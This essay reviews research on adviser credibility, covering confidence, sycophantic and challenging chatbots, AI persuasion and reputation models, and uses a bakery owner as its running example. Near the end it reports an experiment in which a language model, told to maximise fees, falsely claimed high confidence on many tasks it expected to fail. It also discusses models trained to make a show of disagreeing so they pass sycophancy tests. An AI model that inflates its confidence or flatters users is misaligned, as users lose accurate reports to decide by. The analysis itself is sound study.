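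It also matters whose interest the speaker goes against. In *Individual Versus Group Interest Violation*, Petty, Fleming and colleagues (2001) had 66 White students read the opening of an essay by a Black student, Bill Johnston, about who should get a scholarship. In one version, he recommended either himself or another finalist. In the other, he recommended either minority students or the children of alumni. Readers trusted him more when he gave up his own chance of the scholarship, but not when he argued against his group's interest. Arguing against his group surprised them, and in a second experiment this kind of surprise led readers to examine the arguments more closely. Petty and colleagues suggest that going against one's group can seem disloyal as well as unselfish.

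Trust gained by going against self-interest can also reduce scrutiny. Petty and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Priester and Petty (1995) in which the strength of the arguments mattered less to readers when the speaker had gone against self-interest, especially to readers who don't much enjoy thinking. A director who admires an employee for risking a job to criticise the bakery plan may therefore forget to check the employee's sums.

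### Confidence as a commitment

Speakers risk more when they sound certain, as Marsili's account of assertion implies. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) reports two experiments in which an error damaged a witness's credibility more if the witness had been confident about it. After the error, the less confident witness could seem more credible than the confident one.

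Vullioud and colleagues (2017) explain such results by treating confidence as a commitment, which invites others to rely on the claim. Listeners in their research in effect enforced this commitment. *Speaker trustworthiness* (2023) reports that when speakers turned out to be wrong, listeners penalized those they had trusted for their confidence more heavily than those they had trusted for other reasons, such as past accuracy.

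Listeners also consider whether a speaker's confidence was justified. *Speaker trustworthiness* tested this in two online experiments with just over 100 people each. Participants read statements from two witnesses to a car accident, who identified the same man as a passenger, one confidently and the other hesitantly. Next they learned whether the witnesses were right, and then how good their evidence had been. At each stage, they rated both witnesses' credibility from 1 to 6.

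| What participants had learned | Confident witness | Hesitant witness |
|---|---|---|
| **First experiment:** only the statements | 4.38 | 3.79 |
| Both witnesses were wrong | 2.67 | 4.10 |
| The passenger had an identical twin | 4.07 | 3.94 |
| **Second experiment:** only the statements | 4.42 | 4.03 |
| Both witnesses were right | 4.79 | 4.10 |
| Neither could have seen the man's face | 3.43 | 3.94 |

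The confident witness regained most of the lost credibility when the mistake proved understandable. In the second experiment, the confident witness was right but still lost credibility because the identification had been a lucky guess. Likewise, a warning about the bakery could deserve little credit even if the bakery failed, for instance if the adviser had never looked at the figures.

The hesitant witness's rating stayed close to 4 throughout. Hedging somewhat reduces a speaker's influence at first but then protects them almost completely. An adviser who mainly wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to hedge about everything, which would make the hedges uninformative.

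### When listeners can't check

These penalties depend on listeners finding out the truth. In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) tested what happens when listeners don't find out. Participants, mostly students, guessed people's weights from photographs of their heads and shoulders. They could then revise each guess after getting advice from a fictitious adviser who had supposedly seen the whole body. More accurate guesses improved their chances of winning $100. The adviser expressed either about 95 per cent confidence or about 30 per cent, and was either always right or always wrong about the first five photographs.

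In the first study, 184 participants learned the true weight after each of those photographs. On average, they rated the credibility of a confident but wrong adviser at 2.23 and a hesitant but wrong one at 2.84. Confidence slightly helped accurate advisers, who were rated 4.00 when confident and 3.67 when hesitant. It made no significant difference to how far participants followed the advice. They moved 84 per cent of the way towards an accurate adviser's figure and 54 per cent of the way towards an inaccurate one's.

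A second study, with 377 participants, varied how easily they could check the adviser. Some were given feedback on the adviser's accuracy, and their results were much the same as in the first study. Those who got no feedback moved 93 per cent of the way towards a confident adviser's figure but only 60 per cent towards a hesitant one's, and the adviser's accuracy made no difference.

Participants in a third group could earn at most two lottery tickets per photograph and could spend one on feedback. Only 35 per cent of those with a confident adviser ever bought feedback, compared with 53 per cent of those with a hesitant one. The adviser's confidence thus made participants less likely to check whether it was justified. Those who never bought feedback moved 83 per cent of the way towards confident advice and 42 per cent of the way towards hesitant advice. Among those who did buy feedback, the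 adviser's confidence made no difference, but they had chosen to check and so may have been warier to begin with.

Participants' ratings of an adviser were also a poor guide to how much they relied on the advice. They rated a confident adviser 3.54 without feedback and 4.41 when feedback showed the adviser was right, but they followed both about equally. A user who claims to be skeptical of a chatbot's forecasts might likewise rely on them more than that claim suggests.

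Guessing weights is much simpler than judging a business, and few real advisers are wrong five times in a row. Sah and colleagues also use "calibrated" loosely, to describe advisers who were either confident and right or hesitant and wrong. Five photographs are too few to test whether claims made with 95 per cent confidence are true 95 per cent of the time. The study without feedback is still the closest match to the position of the bakery owner, who has to decide long before anyone can test the forecast.

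### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

In the fable of the boy who cried wolf, villagers ignore a real alarm because earlier ones were false. Tornado warnings are a good test of whether people do this, because people can usually see whether the tornado came. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Simmons and Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of warnings had been false. We would expect this if false alarms had taught people to ignore warnings.

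Lim, Liu and Egnoto reached a different conclusion in *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), based on surveys in the south-eastern United States. A county's actual false alarm rate didn't predict whether its residents took protective action. Residents' estimates of the rate were also unrelated to the true figure, so many couldn't have known how much to discount a warning.

Casualty records don't show whether the victims had ignored a warning, and people may misreport in surveys how they respond to one. People may also forgive a false alarm if the danger seemed real at the time, as participants forgave the witness who was misled by a twin. If so, repeated warnings without visible grounds would damage an adviser's credibility more than the same number of near misses.

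An adviser's false alarms are harder to notice than a weather service's. Someone who gives up on opening a bakery because of an adviser's warning never learns whether it would have failed, so a false alarm doesn't damage the adviser's credibility with that person.

### Which cues need something at stake?

Several of these cues require the adviser to have something to lose, but the others require only that the listener know something about the adviser's leanings, record or evidence.

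| Cue | Must the adviser have something to lose? | What the listener needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking against self-interest | Yes | What the adviser stands to lose |
| Confidence as a commitment | Yes, at least a reputation | That an error would come to light and hurt the adviser |
| Telling an audience what it doesn't want to hear | Usually, though a known habit of pleasing people is enough | What the audience wants |
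| Speaking against a known leaning | No | Which way the adviser leans, and how strongly |
| Past accuracy | No | How earlier advice turned out |
| Confidence that matched past accuracy | No | How sure the adviser was each time, and the outcomes |
| Good evidence | No | What the evidence was |

An AI could provide any of the cues that don't require an adviser to have something at stake. But the owner of a new bakery may not know whether any of the assistant's earlier forecasts came true, or whether it tends to flatter or alarm people. Unless the assistant gives reasons the owner can check, the owner has little to judge it by except how sure it sounds.

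## What do people do when an AI disagrees with them?

People seem to take an AI's agreement more seriously than its disagreement. In a 2026 University of Michigan study of 482 adults, participants became more confident in a choice when an AI agreed with it, but their confidence didn't fall significantly when the AI disagreed. They also found the disagreeing AI more machine-like.

That is a poor way to use an adviser. If an AI's agreement is evidence that a choice is good, its disagreement must be evidence that the choice is bad. Suppose the bakery's owner thinks the plan has a 70 per cent chance of being good, and the AI approves 90 per cent of good plans but also 60 per cent of bad ones. An approval should raise the owner's estimate to about 78 per cent, and an objection should lower it to about 37 per cent. The objection should have the larger effect because this AI seldom objects. If owners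 like this one accept the approvals but disregard the objections, asking the AI will make them overconfident, because their average confidence will rise to 76 per cent although only 70 per cent of their plans are good.

The Michigan study had 482 participants and could have missed a small drop in confidence, so it doesn't prove that people disregard objections completely. It is also unclear why the disagreeing AI seemed more like a machine. Participants may have thought it was objecting because of a fixed rule, which would be a reason to discount the objection, or they may have called the AI mechanical because they disliked what it said.

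People may be more willing to hold an AI's disagreement against someone else than against themselves. *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* (Tutella, 2026) describes an experiment in which 135 adults had a short therapy session with a chatbot playing a doctor. The doctor then asked an AI system for a second opinion. When the AI agreed, participants found the doctor's assessment more credible. When it disagreed, they thought the medical question was less certain and the doctor was lazier. The participants had no choice of their own to defend, but the experiment measured their impressions of the doctor, not their confidence in a decision.

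### Personal problems

Hall and Hart (2026) asked 438 people to pick a relationship problem they cared about and discuss it with one of three chatbots. One validated the user's thinking, one challenged it, and one was a popular model with no special instructions. According to Lee (2026), in the Korean article *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, people liked the validating chatbot more than the challenging one, enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again. People who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies and explained their thinking in more depth. The popular model had much the same effects as the validating one.

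Hall and Hart treat the longer, fuller replies as a sign of greater mental effort. That may well be right, but people also write more when they are defending themselves against an objection. As Lee points out, the experiment didn't measure whether anyone made a better decision, and each person had only one conversation.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed people for longer in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to none, and those with an AI discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. Users of the sycophantic AI felt better understood than users of the other two, found the conversations more helpful and more strongly intended to act on the advice. Such advice is easier to act on when it matches what the user already wanted to do. Users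 of the sycophantic AI also felt more certain of their views than users of the challenging AI, but not significantly more certain than users of the neutral one.

In another of the experiments, 500 people tried all three versions without labels and chose the one they would most like to keep talking to. The sycophantic AI was chosen by 54.6 per cent, who tended to say it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. This fits the preference that Cheng and colleagues found.

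When asked directly, people say they want more disagreement. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Designed to Agree* cites a survey of over 2,000 people in 70 countries, in which 77 per cent wished AI did a better job of offering other viewpoints and corrective information. The two results are compatible, because nearly half of the 500 people chose a less agreeable AI, and someone can want correction in general but not enjoy it when the subject is their own marriage.

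Some people act on an AI's advice. Lee cites a South Korean survey of 1,019 recent users of generative AI, of whom 44.1 per cent had used it for mental health or counselling. Of those, 17.8 per cent said they had followed its advice in making a major decision, such as leaving a job or a partner. The survey figures don't show how often the AI had only approved a decision the person had already made.

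### Correcting false beliefs

AI has been better at changing minds when the dispute is about facts. *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment by Esther Boissin and colleagues with 955 people who held a conspiracy theory or another belief that most experts reject. Each person described the belief, rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, and had a two-round conversation with GPT-4o, which argued against the belief with facts and evidence. Confidence fell by about 12 points for conspiracy theories and about 6 for the other beliefs.

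Boissin's team told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an "expert". They also varied how human the tone was. Neither made a measurable difference, and Boissin concludes that it was the evidence that persuaded people. That is plausible, but the experiment supports it only indirectly. The arguments stayed the same throughout, so the experiment can't show how much less persuasive it would have been to contradict people without giving arguments.

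In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) found a large shift in people's views on economic questions after ChatGPT argued against them. Each of the 2,144 American participants disagreed with the consensus among academic economists on at least one of six topics, such as by believing that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control has the benefits its supporters expect. ChatGPT was instructed to argue truthfully for the consensus view over three rounds. Among participants who weren't warned about the AI, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a 0-to-4 scale, and 34.4 per cent reversed their view completely.

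Several differences between these experiments and the ones on personal problems could explain the contrast. The simplest is what they measured. Hall and Hart mostly asked whether people liked the chatbot and how much they thought, while Boissin and DiGiuseppe asked whether people still held a belief, which can change even if they dislike the argument against it.

How much weight an AI's objection deserves also depends on the subject. Someone who asks whether to phone an estranged friend knows far more about the friendship than the AI does, and has good reason to discount its disagreement if it comes without an explanation. On rent control, the AI probably knows more of the research than the user does. It can also give reasons, which the user can judge without having to trust the AI, unlike a bare "I disagree."

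Evidence doesn't always change people's minds, even about factual questions. *Reducing Conspiratorial Belief in 2020 Election Fraud Using ChatGPT* reports that the median change in belief was zero after ChatGPT gave people personalised, civil rebuttals, and that most people ended with the views they had started with. It attributes this to people holding such beliefs with great certainty or moral conviction, or as part of a partisan identity. It also reports that ChatGPT sometimes strayed from its instructions and made unsupported claims, so the rebuttals may have been weaker than Boissin's.

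### Political opinions and tone

Most political opinions are partly about values, so evidence alone can't settle them. *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence* (Hruschka and Appel, 2026) tested whether arguing with an AI could still make people's opinions less extreme. In two experiments, 1,035 Americans rated their positions on gun regulation, energy, the budget deficit and the war in Ukraine. Each then wrote a few sentences about their most extreme position and exchanged at least six messages with a chatbot.

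One version of the chatbot bluntly argued against the participant. Another made counterarguments but hedged them, acknowledged the participant's view, and asked questions to show that it was listening. The first experiment also included a version that was receptive but didn't use these listening techniques. A control group chatted about firefighters.

Participants who were given counterarguments became less extreme than the control group by a little over a quarter of a standard deviation, or about 0.3 points on a scale where the most extreme position scores 5. The blunt and attentive chatbots were equally effective. Across all participants, including the control group, raw scores fell by about twice as much, so the control group's views evidently softened too. This is probably because Hruschka and Appel selected each person's most extreme rating, and such ratings tend to be milder the second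 time. The same may be true of the economic misconceptions, since everyone in that experiment talked to ChatGPT and there was no group that didn't for comparison.

Participants felt warmer towards people who disagreed with them after talking to the attentive chatbot than after talking to the blunt one. They were also more willing to talk to such people and to talk to the chatbot again. Naveed and Fain couldn't separate users' dislike of disagreement from their dislike of bluntness. Hruschka and Appel's results suggest that a developer can make a model's objections more pleasant without making them less effective, at least in politics.

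### Arguing back

An objection from an AI may meet less resistance than the same objection from a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which an AI tried to change participants' minds while presenting itself as either an AI or a human. Participants who thought they were talking to a human argued back more, using more words such as "but" and "however" and giving more reasons for their own position. They were also less persuaded than participants who thought they were talking to an AI.

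Tomaino's explanation is that people enjoy changing someone's mind but assume that an AI's mind can't be changed, so they don't bother arguing with it. Arguing strengthens a person's view by making them think of more reasons for it. The AI's advantage shrank when the experimenters told participants that the AI could be persuaded, or gave them the goal of persuading it. The advantage disappeared when participants received a message and couldn't reply to anyone.

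Boissin's experiment found no such advantage for the AI label. But it compared the AI with an "expert", which may have added authority, and only 45 per cent of participants in the expert group later described the speaker as human. Participants who thought they were talking to an AI used slightly simpler language but argued in much the same way, so the difference in arguing back that Tomaino describes may not have arisen.

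DiGiuseppe and Robison found that warning people about an AI's political bias made it less persuasive, but most of its effect survived. Before the conversation, they told some participants that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources aligned with the opposing party. A stronger warning added information about the possible political ties of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a photograph of him beside Donald Trump or Nancy Pelosi, whichever the participant was more likely to oppose. The lighter warning cut the AI's persuasive effect by 23 per cent and the stronger one by 28 per cent. With the stronger warning, complete reversals fell from 34.4 to 22.1 per cent.

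Participants who saw the stronger version of the warning wrote more and argued more, and there was little sign that they became more dismissive. This fits Tomaino's account, although the experiment doesn't prove that arguing protected their beliefs.

Participants also made poor use of the warnings that ChatGPT was biased. The warnings reduced persuasion whether or not the misconception matched the participant's own party's position. But a Republican who supports rent control and hears that ChatGPT favours Democrats should find its criticism of rent control more persuasive, because the criticism goes against its supposed leaning. People seem to have treated the bias as a reason to distrust the AI in general instead of correcting for it.

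Arguing back can also change the AI's answer. In the pressure tests, models sometimes abandoned correct answers when a user merely disagreed. An owner who argues against a sound warning about the bakery may become more convinced of the plan and also get the AI to withdraw the warning.

### Disclaimers and trust

Developers often rely on a general notice to make users more careful. A German experiment tested this in October 2023 with 508 adults, who read a conversation in which a fictional chatbot explained the use of nanoparticles in sunscreen. Half of them first read a notice that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and its information might be of poor quality.

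The disclaimer had no significant effect on how trustworthy participants found the chatbot or how credible they found its information. It made the chatbot seem very slightly less objective, but the effect was below the minimum the researchers had decided in advance would matter. More than half of the participants failed a check on whether they had read about the chatbot's data sources. Leaving them out didn't change the results, so inattention can't be the whole explanation. Participants' existing attitudes to chatbots predicted their trust much better than the disclaimer did.

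The information about sunscreen was correct, so their trust did no harm in this case. In the economic experiment, people were less persuaded after either warning of partisan bias than after a notice that AI models have biases which their developers try to correct. This suggests that a more specific message can have more effect, but the warnings made people resist answers that agreed with the experts. A useful warning would have to make users doubt false answers more than true ones, and no warning in either experiment was shown to do this.

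In a second German experiment, 1,059 adults read the same information from either the chatbot or a human scientist. On seven-point scales, they rated the scientist 5.64 for trustworthiness and the chatbot 5.11, and they rated the credibility of the information 5.38 and 4.96 respectively. With both sources, participants found the text more objective when it appeared gradually, as if someone were typing, than when it appeared all at once, although this speed is no evidence of accuracy.

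Participants rated a conversation they had only read, on a subject that mattered little to them. Sah and colleagues found that such ratings are also a poor guide to how far people follow advice.

### Persuasive or credible?

A message's persuasiveness is separate from its credibility. Warnings of political bias made ChatGPT less persuasive but no less accurate. In other experiments, people accepted answers that were not credible.

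Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, gave 3,132 people difficult questions that they could decline to answer, choosing ones on which the AI's advice was wrong. With the AI available, participants almost stopped declining. They were right about a third as often as people without the AI, yet nearly twice as confident. Rewarding correct answers and penalising wrong ones made participants more accurate and less likely to ask for or follow the advice. Giving people a stake in their answers can therefore encourage some of the caution that advice from an AI with nothing at stake doesn't, though even these participants declined far less often than people without the AI.

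*"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* reports a similar result from 1,372 participants, who accepted faulty AI reasoning 73.2 per cent of the time and overruled it 19.7 per cent. Even if they had accepted all sound reasoning, they would have been only about 1.4 times as likely to accept sound reasoning as faulty reasoning.

The AI didn't have to overcome a firm opinion in either case, so the results are better evidence of how an AI influences people who lack a firm opinion than of how it persuades people who have one. Hruschka and Appel's chatbots did face firm opinions. They had instructions to oppose whatever the participant believed, so they would have argued against both supporters and opponents of gun control. Because the objection was certain to come, its likelihood ratio is 1. In the terms used for pushback, this was performed disagreement,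 and it still made people's views less extreme. Some of the arguments may have been good ones that participants hadn't considered, but the AI's disagreement alone should not have influenced them.

None of these experiments tested directly whether users can tell sincere pushback from the other kinds, but two findings suggest that they may struggle to. When people chose between three AIs, those who picked the challenging one were more likely than the others to say that it gave the most objective advice, even though Ibrahim and colleagues had designed it to question users' views whatever those views were. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments also called models that agreed with them "objective".

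Users seem to be more suspicious of praise than of criticism. Dunn (2026), in *U-M study finds people trust AI hostility more than positivity*, reports University of Michigan research in which people questioned the authenticity of positive AI-written messages more than that of negative ones. This suspicion is sensible when a model flatters, but if the developer has trained or instructed the model to object, it would lead users to trust criticism that the model gives to everyone.

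## Can a track record take the place of cost?

A user who can't tell a sincere objection from a routine one could look at how the AI's earlier objections turned out. Employers on Freelancer.com similarly began to rely more on workers' past reviews when cover letters stopped being informative. A track record shows how often the sender has been right, which is useful even if the sender has nothing to lose, just as people can learn from experience how far to trust a barometer. It can also give the sender a reason to be honest, if sending a false message means that receivers will ignore its later ones.

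Economists have mostly studied the incentive to protect a reputation. A sender's reputation is what a receiver believes about its honesty and ability, given its past messages and their outcomes. Caring about reputation makes some senders more honest, but it can also make an honest sender say things it doesn't believe.

### Building up trust and cashing it in

Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models a receiver who must decide whether to trust a sender with unknown motives. The sender becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information. Even a sender who wants to mislead the receiver has a reason to do this, because the receiver will then be more likely to believe its later messages. The model also describes when such a sender benefits from using its reputation to deceive the receiver.

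Suppose half of all advisers are honest and always right about small matters, while the other half are dishonest and right about them 60 per cent of the time. After five correct messages about small matters, the chance that an adviser is honest rises from 50 to 93 per cent. But if the dishonest advisers are also always right about small matters and lie only when a lot of money is at stake, the chance stays at 50 per cent.

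People used this tactic in Ettinger and Jehiel's (2021) *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust*, where participants played a repeated game in which one period mattered much more than the others. About a quarter of the time, senders who gained by misleading the receiver told the truth until the important period and then lied. This earned them more than the other observed strategies. Most receivers who hadn't caught the sender lying before weren't cautious in the important period.

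An AI's record could mislead a user in much the same way without any plan to deceive. Training can make a model accurate on questions that raters can check but agreeable on questions they can't. A bakery owner who has checked the AI's arithmetic 20 times and found no mistakes has learned little about how reliable its forecasts are.

Also, only those who benefit from future trust have an incentive to protect it, and for an AI that is the developer, not the running model. This incentive can affect a particular warning only if the developer finds out which warnings were false and trains the model accordingly.

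### Objecting in order to look independent

Advisers can damage their reputations by telling the truth. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, gives the example of a social scientist who advises a policy maker on affirmative action. She isn't racist, but she has concluded that affirmative action is a poor way to address racism. If she says so, the policy maker will think it more likely that she is racist and will discount her advice on other subjects. She may therefore recommend a policy she thinks is wrong, even if she cares only about good policy, so that the policy maker will listen to her in future.

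The same reasoning applies to an adviser whom the user suspects of flattery. Suppose good and bad plans are equally common, and half of all advisers are honest and half are flatterers. Each adviser's evidence about a plan is right three times out of four. Honest advisers report what their evidence shows. Flatterers praise every plan that looks good to them and half of those that look bad. The table uses Morris's formulas to show how likely the user should think the adviser is to be honest, once the user knows how the plan turned out.

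| What the adviser said | The plan succeeded | The plan failed |
|---|---|---|
| Praised the plan | 46% | 29% |
| Objected to the plan | 67% | 67% |

The user began at 50 per cent, so praise lowers the adviser's reputation even when the plan succeeds, and an objection raises it even when the objection is mistaken. An honest adviser who wants to be trusted can therefore be drawn into performed disagreement, objecting to a plan it thinks is good because that makes it look more honest.

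Morris proves that an adviser who cares enough about later decisions conveys no information about the present one. The more often honest advisers object for show, the less the user learns from an objection. A false objection then does less harm to the user's decision, so an honest adviser can justify it more easily. Applicants in Spence's job market would buy more education if they had more to gain from standing out, but in Morris's model a stronger wish to stand out leads every adviser to say the same thing.

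Receivers may still gain from tracking an adviser's record. Morris points out that biased advisers give less biased advice when they have a reputation to protect, and that receivers gradually learn which advisers are biased. Either benefit can outweigh the loss of honest praise. If the present decision matters more than later ones, there is an equilibrium in which honest advisers always tell the truth.

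AI developers have had a reason to make their models look independent since April 2025, when users ridiculed GPT-4o's flattery. A model can score well on many sycophancy tests by never giving in to the user, so a developer who trained for those tests could produce performed disagreement, even though the model itself would have no reputation to protect. Morris's theory explains why a developer might be tempted to do this, but it isn't evidence that any developer has. Researchers have found that some models are stubborn, which fits the theory but could have other causes.

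Users may also suspect an AI of needless alarm. Morris notes that if advisers could be biased in either direction and can send only two messages, an honest adviser can again report truthfully. With a wider choice of messages, advisers tend to choose ones in the middle. For an AI, a middle message might be that the plan has strengths but also some risks, which is true of almost any plan.

An adviser can sometimes gain by saying something unwelcome. Chen and Ishida (2015) show in *Careerist experts and political incorrectness* that unbiased experts sometimes deliberately take an offensive position to improve their reputation. A blunt AI may therefore be no more sincere than a tactful one.

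### Agreeing in order to look expert

Other advisers care less about looking unbiased than about looking competent. In *Reputational cheap talk*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) model an expert that wants people to think its information is accurate. The audience hears the expert's report and later compares it with what happened. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that even with this check, the expert usually can't report everything it knows.

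They begin with a simple case from earlier work. There are two possible outcomes, and the expert's evidence points to the right one with probability *p*. Before hearing any evidence, the expert and the audience agree that one outcome has probability *q*. The expert reports its evidence truthfully only if

1 − *p* ≤ *q* ≤ *p*.

Suppose *p* is 70 per cent, and the bakery's owner and the adviser both start out thinking the plan has an 80 per cent chance of success. The adviser then studies the figures, which point to failure. By Bayes' rule, the chance of success falls to 63 per cent. Success is still more likely than failure, so an adviser who wants to be proved right predicts success. It would have done the same if the figures had looked good, so the owner learns nothing from the prediction. If they had both started at 60 per cent, the same figures would have made failure 61 per cent likely,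 and the adviser would have predicted failure.

The adviser repeats the owner's opinion because it is probably right, not because the owner wants to hear it, though a user could easily mistake this for sycophancy. In a companion paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) show that when everyone is already very sure of one outcome, the expert can't convey any information. An owner with good reason to be confident is therefore unlikely to get a warning from such an adviser, even if the adviser has found a serious problem.

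In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2023) tested the theory in a laboratory, with participants playing reporters and evaluators. As predicted, reporters were more truthful when the outcome was more uncertain and when evaluators assumed they were truthful. Some other behaviour in the experiment didn't match the theory.

The theory also shows why a high rate of correct predictions can mislead. If 80 out of every 100 bakery plans are good, an AI that approves every plan is right 80 per cent of the time, but its approval doesn't help anyone tell good plans from bad ones. The discerning AI from the first bakery example, which warns about 90 per cent of the bad plans and 10 per cent of the good ones, is right 90 per cent of the time. Its advice does help, though its accuracy is only 10 percentage points higher. A useful record therefore has to report the AI's accuracy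 on good plans and bad plans separately.

### The Confidence Game

So far, the adviser's reputation has concerned either its honesty or its ability, but users of an AI are usually unsure about both. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) analyses an AI agent that states its confidence that it can do a task, and a user who decides whether to let it try.

The task is worth 1 to the user. Users who do it themselves always succeed but spend effort worth 0.5, which leaves them with 0.5. Users who delegate it pay the agent a fee of 0.1, and the agent may fail. Delegating is therefore better for the user if the chance of success is above 60 per cent. The agent receives its fee even if it fails.

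The agent knows its chance of success, which is 85 per cent on an easy task and 15 per cent on a hard one, and reports either high or low confidence. An honest agent always reports truthfully, while a strategic one reports whatever will earn it the most fees. Whether honest or strategic, an able agent finds 80 per cent of tasks easy and a less able one only 20 per cent. The user doesn't know which kind of agent this is, and can find out whether it would succeed only by delegating the task. The game has two rounds.

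Because the user is unsure about both the agent's honesty and its ability, a success can improve one part of the agent's reputation and damage the other. Suppose the user starts out 50 per cent sure that the agent is honest and 50 per cent sure that it is able, and that strategic agents always report high confidence. If the agent reports high confidence and succeeds, the user should become 75 per cent sure that it is able but only 46 per cent sure that it is honest. If it fails, the user should be 36 per cent sure that it is able and 13 per cent sure that it is honest.

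Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting is not an equilibrium. Suppose strategic agents reported honestly and the user knew it. The user would take high reported confidence as proof that the task was easy. If the agent then failed, the user would blame bad luck, since even easy tasks fail 15 per cent of the time. An agent with a hard task could therefore claim high confidence, collect the fee and fail without losing the user's trust. In the last round, the agent has even less reason to be honest, because no later fee depends on its reputation.

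How much the agent exaggerates depends on what a failure would cost it. In the example that starts at 50 per cent, a single failure is enough to make the user stop delegating. An agent that bluffs on a hard task earns the first fee but has only a 15 per cent chance of succeeding and keeping the second. An agent that admits the task is hard gives up the first fee, but the user then takes it to be honest and will delegate in the next round if it reports high confidence. Let *δ* be the weight the agent puts on the first fee and 1 − *δ* the weight on the second. Bluffing on every hard task pays if

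*δ* + 0.15(1 − *δ*) > 1 − *δ*,

which means when *δ* is above about 0.46. A more patient agent bluffs on only some hard tasks. It doesn't stop altogether, because if no agent bluffed, users would forgive every failure and bluffing would again be free.

No matter how patient it is, an agent with a very good reputation bluffs on every hard task, because the user will still trust it after a failure. Its good record, which is supposed to reward honesty, lets it exaggerate without losing that trust.

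An agent might also distort in the opposite direction and hide that a task is easy, in order to avoid a test that could damage its reputation. This can occur only when the user thinks honest agents are a minority.

### How a language model played

Arghal and colleagues then gave the agent's role to OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. They told the model its true chance of success on each task, so that any false report would come from the incentives and not from a mistake about its own ability. They tested 100 combinations of the user's beliefs and the weight on the first fee, with 20 easy and 20 hard tasks in each.

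The model reported high confidence on 98 per cent of the easy tasks, but also on 56 per cent of the hard ones, which it had been told it would probably fail. The likelihood ratio of a high report was therefore only about 1.8. Even so, the model bluffed in only 72 per cent of the cases where the theory predicts that a strategic agent would always bluff, partly because it underestimated how willing the user would be to delegate.

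An honest agent would have made the user better off than doing every task alone. Arghal and colleagues calculated that a user who took the model's reports at face value would lose 68 per cent of this gain. A user who knew exactly how the model reported could recover only 29 per cent of that loss. No user could recover the other 71 per cent, which is nearly half of the original gain, because the reports no longer contained the necessary information.

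Users can't recover the information by being sceptical. Suppose half of all tasks are easy and every agent reports as the model did. After a high report, the chance of success is just under 60 per cent, slightly too low to justify delegating. A user who works this out will do every task alone. They avoid being exploited but get no benefit from an agent that knows which tasks it can do.

The incentives also affected the model's answers to real mathematics questions, for which it had to estimate its own chance of being right. Outside the game, it was right 73 per cent of the time and reported an average confidence of 82 per cent. The game roughly doubled this overconfidence. It also reduced the difference in average confidence between right and wrong answers from 28.5 to 13.9 percentage points, making the model's reports about half as good at distinguishing them. When the model reported at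 least 90 per cent confidence, it was right 87 per cent of the time outside the game and 74 per cent of the time in it.

All these results depend on an agent that earns money by being used. The model was instructed to maximise its fees, and was told that it was strategic and that such an agent's report need not match the truth. The 56 per cent figure shows how one model behaved when given this incentive, and doesn't measure how often assistants bluff in ordinary use. Changing the instructions while keeping the same payoffs raised the figure to as much as 86 per cent. The user was a formula, so the losses apply to people only if they would respond as the formula did.

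The incentive is partly realistic. Developers earn more when people use their models more, and people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were more willing to return to an agreeable model. But a developer also loses customers if its AI keeps failing at tasks it said it could do, and the developer can choose to reward accurate reports in training.

In the game itself, a different payment rule would be enough to make the agent honest. If the agent earned the fee only for successful tasks, it would still have a small incentive to bluff, because hard tasks succeed 15 per cent of the time. But if it also lost 0.02 for each failure, a bluff on a hard task would lose it 0.017 on average and earn it only 0.015. As in the animal signals, the penalty can be small as long as it falls mainly on false messages.

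### Warnings that nobody tests

An agent paid for each task has a reason to hide its doubts, while an adviser who depends only on reputation may have a reason to exaggerate them. This is because when people heed a warning, they don't find out whether it was right.

Camara and Dupuis (2019), in *Avoiding Judgement by Recommending Inaction*, give the example of Sarah, who advises Jamal not to invest in Rajeev's start-up. If nobody funds it, Jamal can't tell whether she was right. A film critic who likes a film by a little-known director may still pan it, because readers who don't see it can't find out that they disagree with the review.

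In Camara and Dupuis's model, this temptation is strongest when the audience has low expectations. A negative report then fits what people already believe and prevents them from learning anything that might change their minds. A better reputation can make the problem worse, because people are more likely to follow a respected expert's advice, which makes it easier for the expert to prevent a test. Camara and Dupuis call this the "Guru Effect". They expect competing experts and customer reviews to weaken it by giving the audience other sources of information.

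Even if an AI has no such motive, its record will have the same gap. Suppose it warns 100 bakery owners. Eighty give up their plans and 20 go ahead, of whom 12 fail. The ignored warnings came true 60 per cent of the time, but with only 20 cases the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 39 to 78 per cent. If a fifth of all plans are bad, that means a likelihood ratio between about 2.5 and 14. This range is too wide to tell the flattering AI, whose warnings had a ratio of 4, from the discerning one, whose warnings had a ratio of 9. Even with 80 ignored warnings, of which 48 came true, the interval would run from about 49 to 70 per cent, which is still too wide to tell them apart.

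The ignored warnings are also not a fair sample, and a larger sample wouldn't solve that problem. Owners may ignore the warnings that come with the weakest reasons, in which case the AI is better than its record suggests. Or the owners who ignore warnings may be unusually careless and have worse plans than the others, in which case the record overstates its accuracy. The share of all the warnings that were true could be anywhere from 12 per cent, if none of the 80 abandoned bakeries would have failed, to 92 per cent, if all of them would have.

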